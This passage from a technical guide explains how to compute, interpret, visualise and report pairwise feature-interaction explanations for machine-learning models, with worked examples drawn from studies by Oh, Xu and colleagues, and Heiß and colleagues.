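5. **Run the explanation about ten times.** Use new masks and, if the removal rule is random, new background rows. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were too few on one dataset. Leave out any pair whose sign changes between runs.
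6. **Vary the neighbourhood.** Repeat the fit with a different kernel width or probability of keeping a feature. If a pair's score changes by more than it does between ordinary runs, report the contexts separately.
7. **Retrain before making claims about the world.** Check that the pair reappears in a model trained on separate data.

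## Reading and reporting a pairwise explanation

A pair score measures how the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects, not whether the features raise or lower the output. Its sign depends on the input being explained and on what replaces a removed feature.

### What the sign means

Suppose a model contains the term $c\,x_1x_2$, and the two inputs are independent with means $m_1$ and $m_2$. If random data replace the removed features, any term that involves only one of the two inputs cancels in the second difference, which leaves

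$$c\,x_1x_2 - c\,x_1m_2 - c\,m_1x_2 + c\,m_1m_2 = c\,(x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2).$$

A negative $c$ therefore gives a positive score when one input is above its mean and the other is below. One of Oh's test functions is $2x_1 - 5x_1x_2 + x_3$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score with random replacement | Score with a baseline of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.05 |
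| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.05 |

The coefficient is −5 in every row, so raising either input always lowers the effect of the other. The score of +0.8 is still correct. Raising $x_1$ from its average to 0.9 adds 0.6 to the output when $x_2$ is 0.1 but subtracts 0.2 when $x_2$ is average, a difference of 0.8. The score describes this input compared with typical data, not the direction of the rule the model has learned.

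"Synergy" and "redundancy", the usual names for positive and negative scores, fit only when both features raise the output. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of survival for a patient with neither of two illnesses, 70% with either one and 68% with both. The second difference is $68 - 70 - 70 + 80 = +8$ points, yet the illnesses' effects are largely redundant, because the first illness lowers the prediction by 10 points and the second by only 2 more.

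The sign also changes with the class being explained. In a two-class problem, the probability of one class is 1 minus the probability of the other, so switching classes reverses the sign of every pair score. Oh explains the probability of whichever class the model predicts, so the same interaction can have opposite signs for two people with different predictions. The sign depends on the formula too. In its statistical test, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) subtracts the joint effect from the separate ones, which gives the opposite sign to the one used here.

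### Two mechanisms with the same score

Oh gives an example in which two models with opposite logic, an OR and an AND, produce the same interaction. Each model has two inputs that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count as high above 0.5, so a random replacement is high half the time. The interactions match when both inputs are high in the OR model and only the first is high in the AND model.

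| | OR, both high | AND, only the first high |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(both) | 1 | 0 |
| $v$(first only) | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v$(second only) | 1 | 0 |
| $v$(neither) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of the first | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value of the second | 0.125 | −0.375 |

In both cases the first feature adds 0.25 on its own and nothing once the second is in place. Under OR, this is substitution, because the second feature is already enough. Under AND, it is gating, because the first feature has no effect while the second is low. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, since raising the second input would turn the AND on, while lowering either input alone would leave the OR unchanged.

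The first feature's Shapley value is also the same in both cases, so it does not help to distinguish them. The effect of the second feature on its own differs, at +0.25 under OR and −0.25 under AND.

Oh turns this observation into a label for each feature of a prediction. The method computes three averages over random background rows:

- $A$, the effect of putting only this feature's actual value into a background row
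- $B$, the effect of this feature when all the others have their actual values
- $C$, the effect of putting all the other features' actual values into a background row without this one

It then applies the following rules in order:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | $A$ and $B$ are both negligible |
| Standalone | $A$ and $B$ are about equal |
| Reversed | $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs |
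| Amplified | $B$ is larger than $A$ in size |
| Redundant | $B$ is smaller, and $C$ makes up at least half of the lost effect |
| Gated | $B$ is smaller, and $C$ does not make up the loss |

In the example, $A$ is 0.25 and $B$ is 0 under both OR and AND. $C$ is +0.25 under OR, which makes the first feature redundant, and −0.25 under AND, which makes it gated.

To test the labels, Oh again trained models on functions with known logic. For comparison, Oh derived labels from k-SII scores, using different amounts of information. The table shows how often each method gave the correct label.

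| Information used | Amplified | Redundant | Gated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII: the feature's score and the pair score | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| k-SII: the same, plus the total score of all other features | 98% | 89% | 73% | 100% |
| k-SII: the same as the first row, plus the sign of the partner's score | 99% | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| Oh's $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 98% | 74% | 76% | 100% |

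The zeros follow from the design, since a rule with only those two scores cannot distinguish redundant from gated. Adding the effect of the other features, from either Oh's method or k-SII, mostly resolved the ambiguity. Unlike the second and fourth rows, the third requires the analyst to know which feature is the partner.

Results on real data support the same conclusion. Oh took 170 cases, drawn from four datasets, that the method had confidently labelled redundant or gated, and trained a classifier to predict the label from Shapley quantities. Given a feature's SHAP value and its split into single and interaction parts, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Adding the total score of the other features raised its accuracy to 96%. The labels came from Oh's own rules, which use a closely related quantity, so the result partly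 follows from how the labels were defined.

The labels depend on the threshold for what counts as negligible, which by default is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. At that threshold, labels computed on trained models matched those computed on the true functions about 95% of the time. With a threshold one tenth as large, they matched only 60% to 70% of the time.

A label also describes how a feature relates to all the others together, so it does not show which of them the feature interacts with. For a single reported pair, the analyst can avoid this problem by printing the four outputs next to the score.

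### Smoking and body-mass index

Oh's insurance example shows how to put a score into words. A random forest predicted people's medical charges from features such as age, smoking and body-mass index (BMI). For smokers, the standalone effect of smoking was about \$18,800. Smoking's interaction with the person's other features added \$7,198 on average for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracted \$8,804 for those below 30. The total effect of smoking was therefore about \$26,000 in the first group and \$10,000 in the second.

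The interaction is negative because the standalone effect of smoking is an average over background people, many of whom have a high BMI. It does not mean that smoking lowers the predicted charge for slimmer people, or that a low BMI cancels the effect of smoking. If the analyst used only background people with a BMI below 30, the interaction for a slimmer smoker would probably be much closer to zero, even though the model and the prediction would be the same.

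These figures measure the interaction of smoking with all other features at once. When Oh computed pairs separately, smoking and BMI had by far the strongest interaction, with an average size of \$3,464, followed by age and number of children at \$899. The average for smokers with a high BMI comes from only seven people. Oh also found that the effect of smoking correlated at 0.96 with the change from flipping each person's smoking status. This is a weak check because both numbers come from changing the same feature in the same model. It also doesn't test the split into standalone and interaction effects.

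### Presenting many pairs

Thirty features produce 435 pair scores, which are too many for a reader to take in. For short texts, Patel and colleagues use a square grid with single-feature scores on the diagonal and pair scores elsewhere. The grid shows every score, but the reader has to combine the cells.

Combining pair scores with single-word scores can shorten the display. In "Funny, not bad", splitting the interaction equally between "not" and "bad" gives the Shapley values, which hide the role of "bad". Adding the interaction and both words' scores together instead gives one bar of 2 for "not bad", alongside a bar of 2 for "funny". Tsang and colleagues used this format in their comparison with LIME, where one bar stood for "absolutely" and "no" together. It is easy to read, but it doesn't work when two strong pairs share a word, because the word would have to appear in two bars.

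Xu and colleagues avoid overlapping bars by dividing all the features into groups. Their method, iSHAP, works as follows:

1. It measures each pair's second difference with random sets of other features in place, and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.
2. It links the pairs that pass the test. Features can share a group only if a chain of links connects them.
3. Among the allowed partitions, it looks for the one that minimises
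$$\Big(v(N) - \sum_{G} v(G)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{G} \frac{|G|(|G|-1)}{2},$$
where $G$ runs over the groups and the output with no features is 0.
4. It computes Shapley values with each group as a single player.

The first part of the formula penalises groups whose separate outputs do not add up to the prediction, and the second penalises large groups. For "Funny, not bad", treating the three words separately gives $2 - 1 - 3 = -2$ instead of 4, a squared error of 36. Grouping "not" with "bad" gives $2 + 2 = 4$, with no error and a penalty of $\lambda$. Grouping all three words also gives no error, but the penalty is $3\lambda$. The method therefore selects "funny" and "not bad" for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 36.

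Xu and colleagues applied iSHAP to a model that predicted whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive. For one 55-year-old, SHAP assigned +28.1 percentage points to age, +7.1 to hypertension and −3.6 to diabetes, which oddly makes hypertension look helpful. An explanation with a term for every set of features had 2,516 coefficients, whereas iSHAP produced six groups. One group contained age, hypertension and diabetes, whose separate effects contributed 10.2 points and whose interaction contributed 18.6.

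Xu and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two illnesses as less dangerous in a patient of 55 than in the older patients who dominate the data. An interaction has no direction, so the score could equally mean that being 55 helps more when a patient has these illnesses. The score also combines every interaction within the group, so the reader needs the graph of links to see which pairs contribute.

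Xu and colleagues tested the explanations by mixing the features of two real cases and using the reported scores to predict the model's output for the mixture. On credit data, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the other methods. Its main restriction is that each feature can belong to only one group, which they plan to relax. The t-test can also miss a pair whose second differences are large but average to zero.

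### Showing the shape of an interaction

A score does not show how an interaction would change if the feature values were different. SAILS, the method that models how the slope in one feature varies with the others, can show this across a dataset. Heiß and colleagues choose the plot according to the form of the interaction. If the second feature changes the slope in the same way at every value of the first, one curve is enough. One curve is also enough if the changes have the same shape but different sizes, although it then shows only the shape and not the size. Otherwise, SAILS draws a separate curve for each range of the first feature.

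Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS to a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Sunlight and temperature raised predicted use beyond their separate effects when both were low and when both were high. The researchers suggest that people need lighting and heating when it is dark and cold, and cooling when it is bright and hot. A local pair score would be positive in both situations, and only the plot shows that they lie at opposite ends of the data.

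The test for interactions flagged all six of the other features in this model, so the analyst still had to decide which ones to show. SAILS has other limits:

- **Correlation.** When two features had a correlation of about 0.85 in simulations, the curves covered only narrow ranges. Heiß and colleagues could not compute the measure that identifies curves of the same shape.
- **Larger interactions.** Terms with three or more features disrupted that measure even for features outside those terms. Complicated terms also made the plots a mixture of pairwise and larger effects.
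- **Scope and theory.** SAILS currently covers only regression, and Heiß and colleagues have not proved their central assumption about what the fitted curves represent.

In these simulations, the detection of interactions was more robust than the plots, so the exact shape of a curve calls for more caution than the finding that two features interact.

Plots can be too detailed to help. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that models built from single and pairwise terms often learn surfaces too irregular for an expert to check. Koike instead restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or valley. On bike-rental data, a model with 15 such terms had an error of 66, compared with 100 for a model with only single-feature curves and 49 for one with unrestricted pairwise surfaces. This approach replaces the black box instead of explaining it, but the results give a sense of how much simplifying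 the surfaces can reduce accuracy.

### Do people understand pairwise explanations better?

There is little evidence that pair scores help people understand a model better than single scores do. A direct test would give some people single scores and others pair scores, then ask both groups to predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes this kind of task, called forward simulation, as a common measure of understanding. Participants do not see the model's answer, so they must work it out from the explanation.

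None of the studies below makes that comparison. Tsang and colleagues asked online workers which explanation they preferred, which doesn't show whether they understood it. Xu and colleagues modelled their mixing test on an experiment with human readers, but used a computer to do the adding. Delaunay found that interaction signs helped some readers predict a model, but those readers were language models. Oh did not test the mechanism labels on users.

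Other studies show that people find interactions hard to read:

| Study | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *EUCA* (2021) | Non-specialists | Only a few correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features |
| *FINCH* (2025) | Five machine-learning experts | All struggled with a view that separated single effects from interactions, and three eventually felt they understood it |
| *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) | 25 people, from novices to experts | They answered 34% of questions correctly with heatmaps and 54% with separate curves |

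The curves in the last study showed, for example, how bike rentals changed over the day, with one curve for working days and another for days off. Expertise did not seem to help with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert got 31% right with heatmaps and 65% with curves. But the comparison favoured the curves because everyone saw them first and practised on a simpler model. The plots also described a whole model, so the results may not apply to scores for one prediction.

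Text poses a further difficulty because readers can often guess a model's verdict from ordinary English, such as the phrase "not bad", without learning anything about the model. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) describes a test in which nine annotators guessed a model's verdict on film reviews from highlighted words and phrases. A better test would include cases where the model gets such a phrase wrong.

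Evidence on explanations in general is not much clearer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies. Until someone runs the direct comparison, it seems sensible to show only a few pairs and describe each one conditionally, as in "smoking adds about \$26,000 when BMI is 30 or more and \$10,000 when it is lower".

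### What to report

Another person can repeat a pairwise explanation only if the report includes the choices made to produce it. The table lists these choices, using "Funny, not bad" as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rule | What replaces a removed feature, and which background rows the analyst used | Delete the word |
| Output scale | The quantity, its unit and the class | Raw sentiment score, where positive means favourable |
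| Index | The formula, including its sign, and the highest order | Möbius coefficients up to pairs |
| Masks | Their number, distribution and weights, and the random seed | All eight masks, equally weighted |
| Selection rule | How many pairs the analyst tested, and the threshold for showing one | All three pairs tested, non-zero scores shown |
| Faithfulness | $R^2$ with and without pairs, and the masks used to measure it | 1 with pairs and 0.47 without, on all eight masks |
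| Variation | The spread of each score over repeated runs | None, because nothing was random |

The report should also identify the model version, the exact input, the features, and any parts of the input that stayed fixed.

The removal rule needs particular care when features are correlated. On real data, Oh compared single-feature rankings computed with random background rows to those computed with rows similar to the case being explained. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.8 for insurance charges but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices. Oh recommends reporting both versions for strongly correlated data.

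Variation depends on the amount of sampling, so the report should give both. In Oh's tests, the standard deviation of a feature's interaction effect was about 25% of its total effect with ten background rows, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500. The report should also state the selection rule and how many pairs the analyst examined, because the largest of 435 noisy scores will often look impressive even if no features interact.
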